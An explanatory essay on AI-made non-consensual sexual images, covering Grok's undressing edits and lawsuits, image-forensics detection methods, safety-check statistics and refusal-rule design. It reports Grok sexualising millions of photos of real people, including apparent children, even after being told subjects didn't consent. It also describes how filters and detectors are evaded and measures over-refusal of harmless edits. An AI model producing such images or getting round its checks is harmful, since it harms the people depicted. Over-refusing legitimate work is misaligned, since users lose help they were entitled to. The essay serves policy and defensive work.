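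Such users are certainly at fault, but so is the company if it controlled the tool and could foresee the abuse. The Record's *State AGs sue SpaceX for Grok chatbot’s generation of non-consensual sexual images* (2026) describes Virginia's allegation that executives removed standard safeguards and marketed a "spicy mode" to attract users. If the state proves this, all four grounds would apply to the company.

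In Al-Khatahtbeh's complaint, one group of companies fills most of the roles in the allocation table. According to Bot Mutiny's *Al-Khatahtbeh Sues xAI Over Grok Sexual Images* (2026), she had posted a photograph of herself in a hijab on X. Underneath it, strangers asked for sexual versions, and Grok made the pictures and posted them there. On her account, the strangers only asked for the pictures, while the companies supplied the tool, posted the pictures and ran the platform. She also alleges that X initially hid the pictures from her while leaving them visible to everyone else.

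Some of those pictures showed her in a bikini or without her hijab. The EU's ban probably wouldn't cover them, because it applies only to images that show exposed intimate parts or explicit sexual activity. Her complaint treats the removal of the hijab as a deliberate attack on her religious identity, a harm that depends little on how much skin a picture shows.

The European investigation concerns X as a platform. The Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, found that none of X's three annual risk reports mentioned Grok as a risk, and that one rated the spread of child abuse material a "low risk item". She argues that X had to assess Grok because it is either part of X or a related system. She also cites internal documents suggesting that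 Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, when the chatbot had tens of millions of users. This is evidence that the company spent little on prevention, but it doesn't show what its executives knew.

Law360's *XAI Trained Grok On Child Sex Abuse Images, Survivor Says* describes the class action's claim that xAI fed Grok's abusive pictures back into its training. If the claim is true, xAI would also be a data supplier, having controlled both the generation of the pictures and their use in training. People whom Grok had already depicted would have become sources for later pictures.

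### Is editing a photograph worse than generating from text?

Grok's critics mostly object to its editing of real photographs, and many people would think a tool maker more culpable for that than for generating pictures from text. The best reason is that the maker can more easily foresee harm to a real person, because a request to undress the woman in an uploaded photograph nearly always concerns one, while a request for "a nude woman on a beach" usually doesn't. An editing tool also puts more people at risk, because it works on anyone with one picture online, whereas a general model can draw only the people it has learned to depict.

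But a company can have just as much warning without an uploaded photograph. A prompt with an actress's full name identifies her as clearly as her photograph does, and a fine-tuned model advertised under a private woman's name identifies her before anyone types a prompt. An uploaded photograph, meanwhile, may show the user, a consenting model or an AI-generated face. The company is culpable when it ignores good evidence, whether a photograph or something else, that the person is real and hasn't consented.

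The tool maker may even contribute more when its model generates an image from text than when it edits a photograph. In case 2, the user supplies the woman's face and the tool supplies only the body. If a general model draws her from her name, both come from the company's training of the model. This could matter in American courts, where section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects online services from most claims over information that someone else provided. A company might argue that an edited photograph is partly the user's information. That would be harder to argue about a picture its model produced from a name, though a court might reject the argument in both cases.

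## Detecting partial edits and wholly generated content

Regulators can expect a platform to act on harmful fakes only if it has a way to find them. Platforms and investigators use four main methods, which need different evidence and fail on different pictures.

| Method | What it needs | What it reports | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching | A copy or hash of an earlier picture | The new file resembles the earlier one | Pictures nobody has recorded before |
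| Localisation | Visible or statistical differences between the altered part and the rest | A map of suspect pixels | Edits that look plausible |
| Whole-file classification | Many genuine and generated examples for training | One score for the file | Small edits and unfamiliar generators |
| Reading marks | A watermark or provenance record that has survived | What the mark or record states | Files with no mark |

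### Matching a picture to a known one

Matching relies on a perceptual hash, a fingerprint of the kind that can also recover a lost provenance record. One simple version shrinks the picture to a grid of eight by eight grey squares and writes 1 for each square brighter than the average and 0 for each of the others. The result is a string of 64 bits. The distance between two pictures is

d(a, b) = number of positions at which hashes a and b differ

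and the software declares a match if d is no greater than a chosen threshold, such as 10. Changing the words on a protester's placard might flip two or three bits, so the edited photograph would still match the original. A new picture of the same protester in another pose and place would differ at about 32 positions, like any unrelated picture.

Many current systems use a neural network to calculate the hash, but *Double Down on Defense* (2026) describes them as still comparing it with stored hashes and applying a threshold. It also describes the main attack, which is to change a known picture too slightly for people to notice but enough to push its hash past the threshold.

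Britain's online safety regulator has chosen hash matching as its main technical measure against intimate image abuse. Ofcom's *Statement* (2026) recommends that certain services use a hash database at least as good as the leading one, StopNCII.org. According to SWGfL, the charity behind StopNCII, platforms had until 30 September 2026 to put measures in place, and any that don't use hash matching must show that their alternative works. A ministerial statement in Parallel Parliament's *Monday 1st June 2026* (2026) says the aim is to stop people re-uploading "known" images.

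A picture can go into the database however it was made. Once the undressed photograph in case 2 or the picture from a fine-tuned model in case 4 has been added, later copies of it will match. The IWF likewise adds realistic AI-made abuse images to its hash list. But the first upload of any of these pictures matches nothing. As a result, Fortune (2026) reports, child protection investigators must work out whether each new image shows a child in danger now or came from an AI tool.

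A platform could also store the hash of the woman's clothed portrait. The undressed version might then match on its first upload, because the face, pose and background are the same. Every innocent copy of the portrait would also match, so people have to review some of the matches. Ofcom's *Draft Guidance on appropriate proportion of human review for intimate image abuse* (2026) advises more human review when a service sets its threshold to catch as much as possible, or when nobody has verified that a hashed picture is intimate.

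Reverse image search applies the same idea to pictures on the web. If it finds the original of an edited photograph, anyone can compare the two, as newspapers did with the White House's altered arrest photograph. Software can help when the connection is less obvious. *EditTrack* (2025) tests whether a suspect picture came from a particular original by running both through several editing models. If one model turns both into close matches for the suspect picture and the others don't, that model probably made the edit. *Rel-Zero* (2026) uses the finding that AI editing changes pixel values drastically but tends to preserve the differences between patches of a picture. Both methods need the original or data extracted from it, so neither can help with a picture of an invented woman, and a failed search doesn't prove that no original exists.

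### What whole-file classifiers respond to

A whole-file classifier can check a picture without comparing it to an original. It is a neural network trained on genuine and generated pictures to score how likely a new file is to contain AI-made content. Pandolfini and colleagues tested three classifiers that had been trained only on genuine and wholly generated pictures, using 337,272 edited pictures and 30,620 genuine ones. They measured AUROC, the chance that a classifier scores a random fake above a random genuine picture. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1.0 is perfect.

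AUROC rose with the size of the edited region. All three classifiers were close to guessing when that region covered less than 5% of the picture, and did much better when it covered more than 20%. The best classifier did as well on edits covering about 65% of the picture as on wholly generated pictures.

The three classifiers scored only 0.53 to 0.60 on regenerated edits, in which every pixel is new, compared with 0.59 to 0.71 on edits that changed only a masked region. A picture therefore does not always become easier to detect as more of it changes, although the results above suggest that it would.

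The two groups differed in other ways too. The newest generators in the test, Adobe Firefly and the Flux family, had the smallest regions to change, on average 5.5% of the picture, while four older tools averaged 56.4%. The best classifier averaged 0.95 and 0.91 on pictures that two older Stable Diffusion models had fully regenerated, but only 0.41 to 0.45 on edits by Firefly and Flux. A score below 0.5 means that it usually rated the genuine picture as more likely to be fake than the edited one. The test shows that the share of new pixels is a poor guide to how easily an edit can be detected unless we also know which generator produced them. Because the groups differed in these ways, it doesn't show that regeneration itself makes an edit harder to detect.

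In *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts*, Nebioglu, Bilgiç and Popescu (2026) found a likely reason. The autoencoder in most current editors leaves a faint statistical trace across the whole photograph. When the researchers restored the original pixels outside the edited region in 30,000 edited pictures, leaving the generated content in place, the accuracy of two commercial detectors fell from over 90% to about 55%. In another test, a classifier flagged 91% of genuine photographs that had only been passed through the autoencoder. Replacing the generated content with real content changed its results by about one percentage point.

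These classifiers can easily get cases 1 and 2 the wrong way round. If a chat-based tool regenerates a photograph to brighten it, the harmless result carries the trace, and the classifier may flag it. If an undressing app splices a generated body into the original photograph, most of the picture carries no trace, and the classifier may accept it as genuine. Some common editing programs already offer this kind of splicing, so a user can defeat the classifier without meaning to.

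One detector, designed to avoid such shortcuts, was still 81% accurate after the researchers restored the original pixels. But it scored only 56% on edits covering a fifth of the picture or less, and these made up 76% of the test.

### Partly swapped faces and partly altered videos

Reddy and Das (2026), in *RLDF*, tested how the size of the edited region affects the detection of face swaps. They made full face swaps with eight programs, then pasted only part of each new face, such as the eyes or mouth, onto the genuine photograph. Twelve existing detectors generally did worse as the pasted region shrank. The table shows the AUROC of one detector, Effort, on swaps by three of the programs.

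| Swapping program | Eyes only | Whole face |
|---|---|---|
| BlendFace | 0.63 | 0.77 |
| FaceDancer | 0.77 | 0.96 |
| E4S | 0.93 | 1.00 |

For each program, the whole face was easier to detect than the eyes. But the detector did better on eyes from E4S than on whole faces from BlendFace, so the choice of program can matter more than the size of the edit. Reddy and Das also report that performance drops by up to 10.5% from older tests to theirs, but by their averages, nine of the twelve detectors scored higher on the new test than on five older collections. Comparisons between regions within the new test are therefore more reliable than comparisons between tests.

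The video tests by Brison and colleagues also suggest that partial edits are not always harder to detect. They tested seven detectors and people on wholly generated clips and on clips with partial changes, such as swapped faces, removed objects and altered colours. The table gives the average probability that each judge called a clip fake.

| Judge | Full fakes | Partial fakes | Genuine clips |
|---|---|---|---|
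| NPR | 56% | 11% | 4% |
| DeMamba | 38% | 17% | 19% |
| AIGVDet | 34% | 14% | 16% |
| FatFormer | 16% | 29% | 1% |
| C2P-CLIP | 16% | 41% | 0.4% |
| UnivFD | 8% | 20% | 5% |
| CNNDetection | 0% | 0.1% | 0.7% |
| People | 77% | 70% | 24% |

Three detectors did better on the partial fakes. DeMamba and AIGVDet gave partial fakes slightly lower suspicion scores than genuine clips, which makes their scores misleading for detecting partial fakes. An average can also hide large differences between kinds of edit. C2P-CLIP detected every face swap but only 17% of the clips in which software had removed an object.

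Brison and colleagues suggest that some detectors look for fine statistical traces while others respond more to the picture's content. All seven detectors had scored at least 84% on their developers' own tests, so a high published score is weak evidence of how well a detector will perform on new material. Because the "full" group includes clips that began with a real frame, the table doesn't isolate wholly synthetic video.

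### Finding the altered region

Localisation software is designed to show which part of a picture somebody changed. Zhuang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Can You Find the Edit When Nothing Looks Wrong?*, tested nine publicly available tools on edits of 6,500 photographs. Four editing models each replaced the same object twice, once with something plausible and once with something odd. For example, a chair at a formal dining table could become a different chair or a traffic barrier.

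The researchers measured the overlap between the edited area and the area each tool marked, as in the tests of EditGuard and PAI, with 1 as a perfect match. On plausible edits to photographs from one standard collection, the tools' average overlap ranged from 0.03 to 0.19. If the two areas are the same size, an overlap of 0.19 means the tool found about a third of the edit, and about two-thirds of the area it marked was unedited.

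The tools did worse on plausible edits than on odd ones in 26 of 27 comparisons, covering nine tools and three photograph collections. They seem to respond partly to strangeness, which is a serious weakness in a tool meant to find deception, because a deceptive image, such as one of an arrested woman in tears, can look quite ordinary. Another program estimated the correct regions for this test, so some of the low overlap may come from that program's mistakes. The gap between plausible and odd edits is stronger evidence, because the researchers processed both in the same way.

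Marks can supply information that the pixels don't, but an edit can destroy them. *Distortion-Free Semantic Watermarks for Black-Box Generative Models* (2026) tested its own watermark on generated pictures after an editing model had replaced the main subject, the scene or the action. AUROC was 0.54, 0.46 and 0.54 respectively, which is close to guessing. The watermark's designers had trained it to survive edits that keep the main content, so this isn't a fair test of watermarks in general. It does show that an edit can leave an entirely AI-made picture with no detectable mark, even if the picture carried one at first.

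### How well people do

In the study by Brison and colleagues, 80 people each judged 20 short clips and were right 75.3% of the time. According to the paper's summary, partial edits reduce human accuracy by over 30%, but the gap in the results table is much smaller, with people flagging 76.6% of full fakes and 70.0% of partial ones. The gap is small partly because the partial group included recoloured animals, which people spotted 98% of the time. They caught only 61% of face swaps and 59% of clips with a removed object.

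Restoring original pixels also makes pictures harder for people to judge. In a study of 153 people by Nebioglu and colleagues, accuracy fell from 63.8% on ordinary AI edits to 56.2% on their spliced versions.

Reddy and Das asked 37 people to rate 14 partly or fully swapped faces from 0 for completely real to 5 for completely fake. The average rating was 2.34, and individual pictures averaged as low as 1.11. But the researchers had chosen only pictures that a detector had already missed, and they included no genuine faces for comparison. The survey shows that some swaps can fool both software and people, but not how often people miss swaps in general.

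People's accuracy in detecting wholly generated faces also varies. Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5*, tested 524 people on faces from five generators. Accuracy depended strongly on the generator, and faces from newer generators were not always harder to detect. Training people to look for specific faults, such as badly formed teeth or overly smooth skin, improved their performance under most conditions. When 342 of them were tested again five months later, their accuracy had not fallen significantly.

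### Altered speech and edited text

Hashmi, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *Fooling the Mind Twice*, tested 110 people on videos from two collections. Half the videos were genuine. On first viewing, they were right 63.3% of the time for the first collection and 59.5% for the second. The fakes in the first collection had an altered voice, an altered picture or both. The 63.3% figure covers all three kinds, so it doesn't show how well people notice an altered voice by itself, let alone a single altered word.

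Those people watched the videos again after learning the right answers, but their accuracy reached only about 68% on each collection. They also overestimated their accuracy by about 12 percentage points. Automatic detectors in earlier research had scored between 87.5% and 97.5% on the first collection's videos, though this doesn't show that the detectors could find a short edit in a long recording.

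A half-second word makes up less than 1% of a one-minute recording, so a single score for the whole file can easily miss it. It is better to score short stretches separately and report the time of anything suspicious. Even this can fail if somebody has only cut a word out, as with "never" in the mayor's denial. The cut may leave a jump in the background noise, but only the unedited recording would show which word is missing.

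Detecting AI-edited text has a similar problem. Many text detectors measure how predictable each word would be to a language model and average the result over the passage, since generated text tends to use likely words. Changing one word in a 200-word speech barely affects that average. Correcting the grammar throughout a student's essay may affect it much more, because correct sentences are usually more predictable, even though the ideas and most of the words are still the student's.

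Edited text also has no equivalent of the faint trace left across a regenerated photograph, so the altered words are hard to find without the earlier draft. If the draft is available, an ordinary word-by-word comparison shows every change. A teacher or editor who needs to know what AI changed will therefore learn more from a saved draft than from a detector's score.

### False alarms among 100,000 uploads

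A detector that makes few mistakes on a balanced test can produce mostly false alarms in practice, because harmful pictures are rare. Sightengine, one of the two commercial detectors that Nebioglu and colleagues tested, caught 86.2% of ordinary AI edits but 12.0% of edits with the original pixels restored. Its other results imply that it wrongly flagged about 1% of genuine photographs.

Suppose a platform runs a detector with these rates on 100,000 uploads, of which 100 are harmful edits. Most of the others have harmless edits, including 10,000 made with AI tools that regenerate the whole picture. The upload numbers are invented, and the example assumes that ordinary cropping and brightening don't raise the 1% error rate.

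| Uploads | Number | Share flagged | Number flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless, unedited | 29,900 | 1% | 299 |
| Harmless, cropped or brightened without AI | 60,000 | 1% | 600 |
| Harmless, regenerated by an AI tool | 10,000 | 86.2% | 8,620 |
| Harmful, regenerated | 50 | 86.2% | 43 |
| Harmful, spliced into the original | 50 | 12.0% | 6 |

The detector flags 9,568 uploads, and 49 of them are harmful, about one in 195. Moderators would need almost 80 hours to check all the flagged uploads at half a minute each, and they would not see the other 51 harmful pictures, which the detector missed.

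The detector correctly recognises 8,620 pictures as AI-edited, but the platform wanted to find harmful ones, so most of the false alarms aren't technical errors. A more accurate AI detector would flag even more of the harmless edits. If the platform could ignore the regenerated pictures that people had edited harmlessly, 899 false alarms would remain, still about 18 for every harmful picture it found. To do that, it would need some other way of telling which edits are harmless.

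### Choosing a method and reporting the result

Knowing whether a picture was edited or wholly generated helps an investigator choose where to look. For an edited photograph, it is worth searching for the original first, because finding it can reveal exactly what changed. A picture from a model that can already generate the woman's face has no original to find, so a classifier or a surviving mark is more promising. Matching works on both kinds of picture once somebody has reported a copy.

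The investigator often won't know at the start whether a picture is partly edited or wholly generated, so it makes sense to try several methods and report their findings separately. "The background matches this photograph, but the face doesn't" is more useful than "87% fake", which a reader could take to mean that 87% of the picture is false. If localisation finds nothing, the investigator should mention in the report that the software often misses plausible edits.

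Developers should also test detectors separately on masked edits, regenerated edits and wholly synthetic pictures. Suppose a test contains 900 wholly synthetic pictures and 100 small edits. A detector that catches 99% of the first group and 10% of the second will find 901 of the 1,000 fakes. Its developers can then advertise a detection rate of 90%, although it misses nine out of ten small edits. Results for edits should include the size of the changed region and the generator used, since either can have a large effect on detection.

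None of these methods detects consent or harm. If a man posts a genuine intimate photograph of a former partner without her permission, a perfect AI detector will correctly report that it is real. If a model agrees to let an advertiser alter her portrait, the detector will correctly report the edit, even though it wrongs nobody. Matching against StopNCII can stop the former partner's photograph from spreading, but only because a person has already identified it as an intimate image that shouldn't be shared.

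## Deciding what an image model should refuse

A company that runs an image model can refuse a request, leaving no harmful picture to detect. It could base its refusals on whether the user has supplied a photograph of a real person, or on what the finished picture would show. These two rules lead to different decisions in several of the six cases.

### Three points at which to check

Before releasing a picture, a system can check the file the user supplied, the prompt, and the picture itself. In case 2, the undressed photograph, it has to consider all three together, because the file is an ordinary portrait, the prompt may not show whether "her" means a real woman or a cartoon, and the finished picture doesn't show that she was clothed in the original. In case 4 there is no file, and if somebody has fine-tuned the model on the woman's pictures, the prompt may identify her only by a made-up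 word.

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* describes all three checks. A language model first screens the request. A second model that can interpret pictures and text then examines everything the user supplied and, later, the output. The company also analyses supplied pictures and prompts together to find malicious edits.

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026), which covers the previous version, reports how many violations each check would have stopped in a test using prompts designed to produce forbidden pictures. In thinking mode, the model reasons before drawing and often turns a harmful request into a harmless picture.

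| | Standard mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures that broke the rules | 685 of 3,112 | 464 of 6,944 |
| Caught by the prompt check | 77.2% | 47.8% |
| Caught by the image check | 87.3% | 76.9% |
| Caught by at least one | 96.1% | 87.5% |

The image check caught more forbidden pictures than the prompt check in both modes, but the prompt check caught some that the image check missed. In standard mode, 27 forbidden pictures passed both checks. We would expect about 20 if the two checks made unrelated mistakes, so they tend to miss some of the same pictures. In both modes, about 99% of attempts ended without a forbidden picture getting through.

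OpenAI reports that 0.52% of prompts meant to produce sexual violations succeeded with version 2.5, compared with 2.07% with version 2.0. These percentages are consistent with one successful prompt out of 193 for version 2.5 and four out of 193 for version 2.0, a difference too small to show that the newer version is safer. OpenAI breaks the results down by subject, not by whether the user supplied a photograph, so they don't show whether the system protects the woman in case 2 better than the woman in case 4.

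### Grok's editing tool

By spring 2025, users of X could ask the @Grok account to edit pictures. In July, xAI introduced a model that better preserved the face in a source photograph, according to the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026). On 23 and 24 December, the company added an "Edit Image" button to pictures on X, including those in other people's posts.

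On 28 December the @Grok account posted an apology for a picture of two young girls in sexualised clothing. Three days later Elon Musk shared a picture Grok had made of him in a bikini, and use of the tool rose sharply. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reports that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images between 31 December and 8 January, about 14 times as many as in the previous nine days.

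Several groups estimated how many of the images were sexual. Conger and colleagues made an estimate for The New York Times and also describe one by the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a nonprofit. AI Forensics, a European research group, published its own figures in *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026). Bloomberg Law's *Musk's Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026) reports a count by the researcher Genevieve Oh for a single day.

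| Count by | Images examined | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| The New York Times | 525,000, from 1 to 7 January | At least 41% were sexualised images of women, or 1.8 million of the 4.4 million |
| CCDH | Random sample of 20,000, from 29 December to 8 January | 65% sexualised, or about 3 million in total |
| AI Forensics | 20,000, from 25 December to 1 January | 53% showed people in minimal clothing |
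| Oh | One day's output in early January | About 6,700 an hour were sexually suggestive or undressed someone |

The New York Times estimate is the most cautious, because it covers only women and the reporters checked some of the software's judgements by hand. CCDH included men and children, and counted anyone in underwear or swimwear. It also estimated that more than 23,000 of the images showed children. That figure is based on 101 images in the sample, so sampling error alone gives a range of about 19,000 to 28,000, and judging age from a picture adds uncertainty.

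These counts don't show how many of the people had consented, or how many pictures began with a photograph. But AI Forensics found that 95% of the posts mentioning @Grok were replies to someone else's post, which suggests users were mostly altering other people's pictures.

X limited image generation to paying users on 8 or 9 January. According to AI Forensics, verified users made 22% of the images before the change and nearly all of them afterwards. The deepfake expert Henry Ajder told Fortune (2026) that "a month's subscription is not a robust solution". The limit reduced the number of pictures, but paying users could still make images that undressed strangers.

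On 14 January the company announced that it had stopped the Grok account from editing "images of real people in revealing clothing such as bikinis". Bloomberg Law's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026) reports that this applied to all X users, including paying users. The company also said it would block users from generating pictures of real people in bikinis, underwear and similar clothing, but only where such pictures are illegal, as SWGfL's *Grok Restricts Undressing Features But Only Where It Is Deemed Illegal* points out. Musk said Grok was still supposed to allow "upper body nudity of imaginary adult humans", as in R-rated films, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge*.

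These rules roughly followed traceability. X banned revealing edits of a real woman's photograph everywhere, which covers cases 2 and 3. It blocked similar pictures generated from her name, as in case 4, only where the law required, and it allowed nude images of an invented woman, as in case 6.

### What testers found afterwards

AI Forensics found that the share of @Grok's images showing people in minimal clothing had fallen below 10% by 13–14 January. Since the company announced its editing rule only on 14 January, earlier, unannounced changes probably caused much of the fall.

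The new rule also left gaps. Conger and colleagues found that Grok mostly ignored requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits, and that the restrictions didn't apply to Grok's separate app and website. After the company announced its restrictions, nine journalists tested Grok for Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026). Grok sometimes produced sexualised images even after they warned it that the people shown did not consent. The Independent's *Grok generates sexualised images even when told subjects don’t consent* adds that Grok edited some photographs after the testers described the people in them as abuse victims.

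IBTimes UK reports that in June WIRED found dozens of highly sexualised images and videos of famous women on Grok's website. The companies removed them after WIRED enquired. Researchers told WIRED that the filters added since January seemed to have reduced the undressing of real people. On this evidence, the restrictions partly worked, and worked better on X than on Grok's own site.

The companies and their critics disagree about why the safeguards failed. X and xAI told the Privacy Commissioner of Canada that "adversarial users" had deliberately evaded them, while AI Forensics found that simple, direct requests were enough. Both could be true of different requests, but failures on simple requests should be fixed first. The Privacy Commissioner concluded in June that the companies had still not shown that their newer safeguards were effective. The companies have since promised quarterly reports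 and independent audits (Privacy Commissioner of Canada, 2026).

### Rules at OpenAI, Google and Alibaba

OpenAI's rules for its image tool depend mainly on what a picture shows. They forbid political, sexual or otherwise sensitive deepfakes of real people, but users may upload photographs of adults for ordinary edits. For example, PhotoWorkout's *We Ran OpenAI’s New Image Model on Real Photos* describes relighting a portrait to look as if it had been taken in a studio. OpenAI runs additional safety tests for high-risk content involving minors.

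Public figures are harder, because news and satire can conflict with the interests of the person shown. When OpenAI launched an earlier version of the tool, it let users generate images of adult public figures from text alone, under the same safeguards as for edits of uploaded photographs, and let public figures opt out (*Addendum to GPT-4o System Card*, 2025). *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities*, which explains the launch decisions, argues that companies rarely count the good uses they prevent by planning for the worst case.

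OpenAI was stricter with Sora 2, its video generator. At launch, it restricted uploads of all videos and of any picture with a photorealistic person, whatever the user wanted to do with them. It also set stricter thresholds for content involving minors. OpenAI has therefore used a rule about the source for one product and a rule about content for another. It presented the Sora restrictions as part of a gradual release, so they may reflect uncertainty about a new tool more than a settled view about photographs.

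*Text-Aware, Vision-Blind* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares the policies of OpenAI, Google and Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, across 11 categories of risky content. All three companies prohibit sexual, hateful and violent images. OpenAI's policy is the only one that addresses political images and the only one that covers all 11 categories. Its full coverage isn't surprising, because the list came from an older OpenAI policy. Each category describes what a picture shows, regardless of whether the user supplied a photograph.

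Policies don't always predict what a chatbot will refuse. WIRED gave several chatbots prompts like those behind the Grok images of famous women. ChatGPT, Meta AI and Claude refused them, while Google's Gemini refused one and produced an image for another.

### Measuring refusals and over-refusals

Yang and colleagues also built EditSafetyBench, which tests how editing systems handle different combinations of picture and instruction. They paired each of 660 images, half safe and half unsafe, with the same nine instructions. Three instructions were neutral, such as improving the quality, three asked the system to reduce a risk, for example by blurring private details, and three asked for something harmful. They sent the resulting 5,940 requests to four systems. The table shows the share that each system blocked.

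| Request | Gemini | GPT Image | Qwen, online service | Qwen, run locally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful instruction, any image | 87.1% | 81.6% | 7.2% | 0% |
| Neutral instruction, unsafe image | 24.2% | 22.4% | 12.0% | 0% |
| Requests the system should allow | 14.0% | 11.5% | 4.7% | 0% |

Gemini and GPT Image responded mainly to the instruction. When the instruction was harmful, it made almost no difference whether the image was safe. Yang and colleagues count blocking neutral edits to unsafe images as a success but admit this is debatable. Brightening a violent photograph may add no harm, but sharpening a stolen nude could make it more damaging.

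The last row measures over-refusal. It includes requests to blur or obscure unsafe images, and Gemini and GPT Image refused about a fifth of these requests. They might therefore refuse to help a woman hide her face in an intimate photograph. Over-refusal was much lower on 200 everyday images unrelated to any risk category, at 3.6% for Gemini and 0.7% for GPT Image.

The systems generally responded weakly to the images themselves, but sexual images were an exception. Across all nine instructions, GPT Image allowed 60.4% of requests with safe images in the sexual category but only 14.8% of those with unsafe ones. It allowed 70.4% of requests with unsafe political images, while Gemini allowed 34.8%. Filters for nudity have existed for years, and political harm depends much more on context.

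The closest match to case 2 is a harmful instruction paired with a safe image. Gemini allowed 13.1% of these requests and GPT Image 18.5%. But the instructions covered every kind of risk and were the same for every image, so none asked specifically to undress the person shown. The researchers recorded whether the system returned a picture, not whether the picture was harmful. They tested an older Gemini model and a smaller version of GPT Image, so the current products may do better.

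Half the images in the test were AI-generated. Gemini and GPT Image treated them almost the same as the human-made ones, with a difference of less than two percentage points. This suggests that neither system had a special rule for genuine photographs, although not all of the human-made images showed people.

### A stricter rule for supplied photographs

A company could adopt a "source rule", refusing to alter any photograph of a real person until that person had confirmed their consent. There are three main arguments for this rule.

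An uploaded photograph usually means that the request concerns a real person, and the system doesn't need to know her name to protect her.

The company can also ask the person in the photograph for consent. A short live video could confirm that the user is the person shown, and if it is someone else, the company could send that person a request for approval. The Privacy Commissioner of Canada found that people who post innocent photographs would not expect a tool to sexualise them, and that companies need express consent for this. X and xAI had no process for obtaining it. A tick-box would be almost worthless, since a man who wants to digitally undress a colleague will also falsely claim to have consent. In Reuters' test, Grok sometimes went ahead even when the user volunteered that there was no consent.

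The last argument is that edits of a photograph are convincing. They can keep the woman's own face, and often her room or clothes, which would make it harder for her to persuade an employer that the picture is fake. But this difference is shrinking, because a model fine-tuned on a few photographs can also produce a good likeness. And if the picture is wholly synthetic, she has no original to show the employer.

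The source rule doesn't cover case 4, because the user supplies no source image. A famous actress would need other safeguards, as would a private woman whose former partner had fine-tuned a model on her pictures. The rule also doesn't cover sexual pictures of invented children. American law may protect someone who keeps such pictures at home, but that doesn't oblige a company to make them.

The source rule would also block much harmless work. A wedding photographer who wanted to brighten a group portrait would need every guest's consent, and a grandson could not restore a picture of his dead grandmother because she could not consent. Gemini and GPT Image refused only a few per cent of harmless requests on everyday images, while the source rule would refuse nearly all of those that showed people, unless the people had already agreed. Limiting the rule to sexual edits would avoid this, but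 it would then depend on what the picture shows as well as where it came from.

### Refusing by likeness and content

Under the alternative, the content rule, the company ignores the upload and refuses a sexual picture if it shows a recognisable real person who hasn't consented, or anyone who appears to be a child. The rule treats cases 2, 3 and 4 alike, as the main accounts of the wrong do. It also fits the Privacy Commissioner's view that a deepfake is personal information because it appears to be about a particular person, even if what it shows is false.

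The difficulty is knowing whether the person is real. A prompt check can catch an actress's name, but to protect a private woman, the company would need to compare every sexual picture with a register of people who had asked for protection. The hashes that platforms use to block known images wouldn't help, because a new picture of her has a new hash, so she would have to let the company store a numerical description of her face. A leak would then expose the people with the most reason to worry.

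Face matching also produces false matches, which become more likely as the register grows. With a million faces on the register and a false-match rate of one in ten million per comparison, the system would wrongly refuse nearly one in ten sexual pictures of invented adults. A stricter threshold would reduce these refusals but miss more of the women on the register.

A wrong refusal matters less here than in most uses of face recognition, because the user can ask again and get a different invented face. In case 5, refusing has some value, because the real woman's colleagues might recognise her in the image. Benn's twins are a harder case, because the system can't satisfy both if one performs in pornography and the other puts her face on the register.

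The content rule also has to define what counts as sexual, and Grok's leotard images show how a system can stay just outside that definition. Software that estimates age will sometimes refuse pictures of adults who look young. That is acceptable for sexual pictures, because allowing one of a child who looks adult is much worse.

### Combining the rules

A supplied photograph can make the content rule more accurate, because the system can compare the person in the output with the one person in the upload instead of searching a million faces. At the same error rate per comparison, the chance of a false match falls from nearly one in ten to one in ten million. The company doesn't need to know who the person pictured is, and that person doesn't have to register.

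A combined rule would therefore allow ordinary edits but refuse a sexual output if the person in it matches someone in a supplied photograph who hasn't confirmed consent. If no photograph is supplied, the rule would rely on names and the register. It would always refuse sexual images of anyone who appears to be a child.

The table applies the three rules to realistic pictures when nobody has confirmed consent. In the ordinary version of case 2, the user changes the colour of the woman's coat. In the sexual version of case 1, the user brightens a real nude photograph. "If recognised" means the system refuses if the prompt names a real woman or the face matches one on the register.

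| Case | Ordinary: source rule | Ordinary: content or combined rule | Sexual: source rule | Sexual: content rule | Sexual: combined rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Brightened photograph | Refuse | Allow | Refuse | If recognised | Refuse |
| 2. Altered photograph, face untouched | Refuse | Allow | Refuse | If recognised | Refuse |
| 3. New picture from her photograph | Refuse | Allow | Refuse | If recognised | Refuse |
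| 4. Model knows her face | Allow | Allow | Allow | If recognised | If recognised |
| 5. Chance double | Allow | Allow | Allow | If recognised | If recognised |
| 6. Invented woman | Allow | Allow | Allow | Allow | Allow |
| 6, but with an invented child | Allow | Allow | Allow | Refuse | Refuse |

The combined rule improves on the content rule in the sexual versions of cases 1 to 3, where it protects a private woman who has never heard of the register. It improves on the source rule because it allows harmless retouching, protects some of the women in case 4 and covers invented children.

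It would still allow harmful edits that aren't sexual, such as the altered photograph of Nekima Levy Armstrong's arrest, which the source rule would have blocked. A company could also refuse edits that change a person's expression or skin colour in what looks like a news photograph, but the system would have to distinguish these from an actor's request to look sad on a poster. Gemini and GPT Image treat political content differently, which suggests that companies don't yet agree on such judgements.

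No refusal rule helps when someone runs an open model without safeguards on their own computer. In Yang and colleagues' test, the local version of Qwen allowed all 5,940 requests. *UniSAFE* (2026), a broader safety test, found no sign of working filters in any of the open-source models it tested. GPT-5 had a high rate of harmless results in that test, but most of them were refusals, and that protection depends on the company keeping control of the system.
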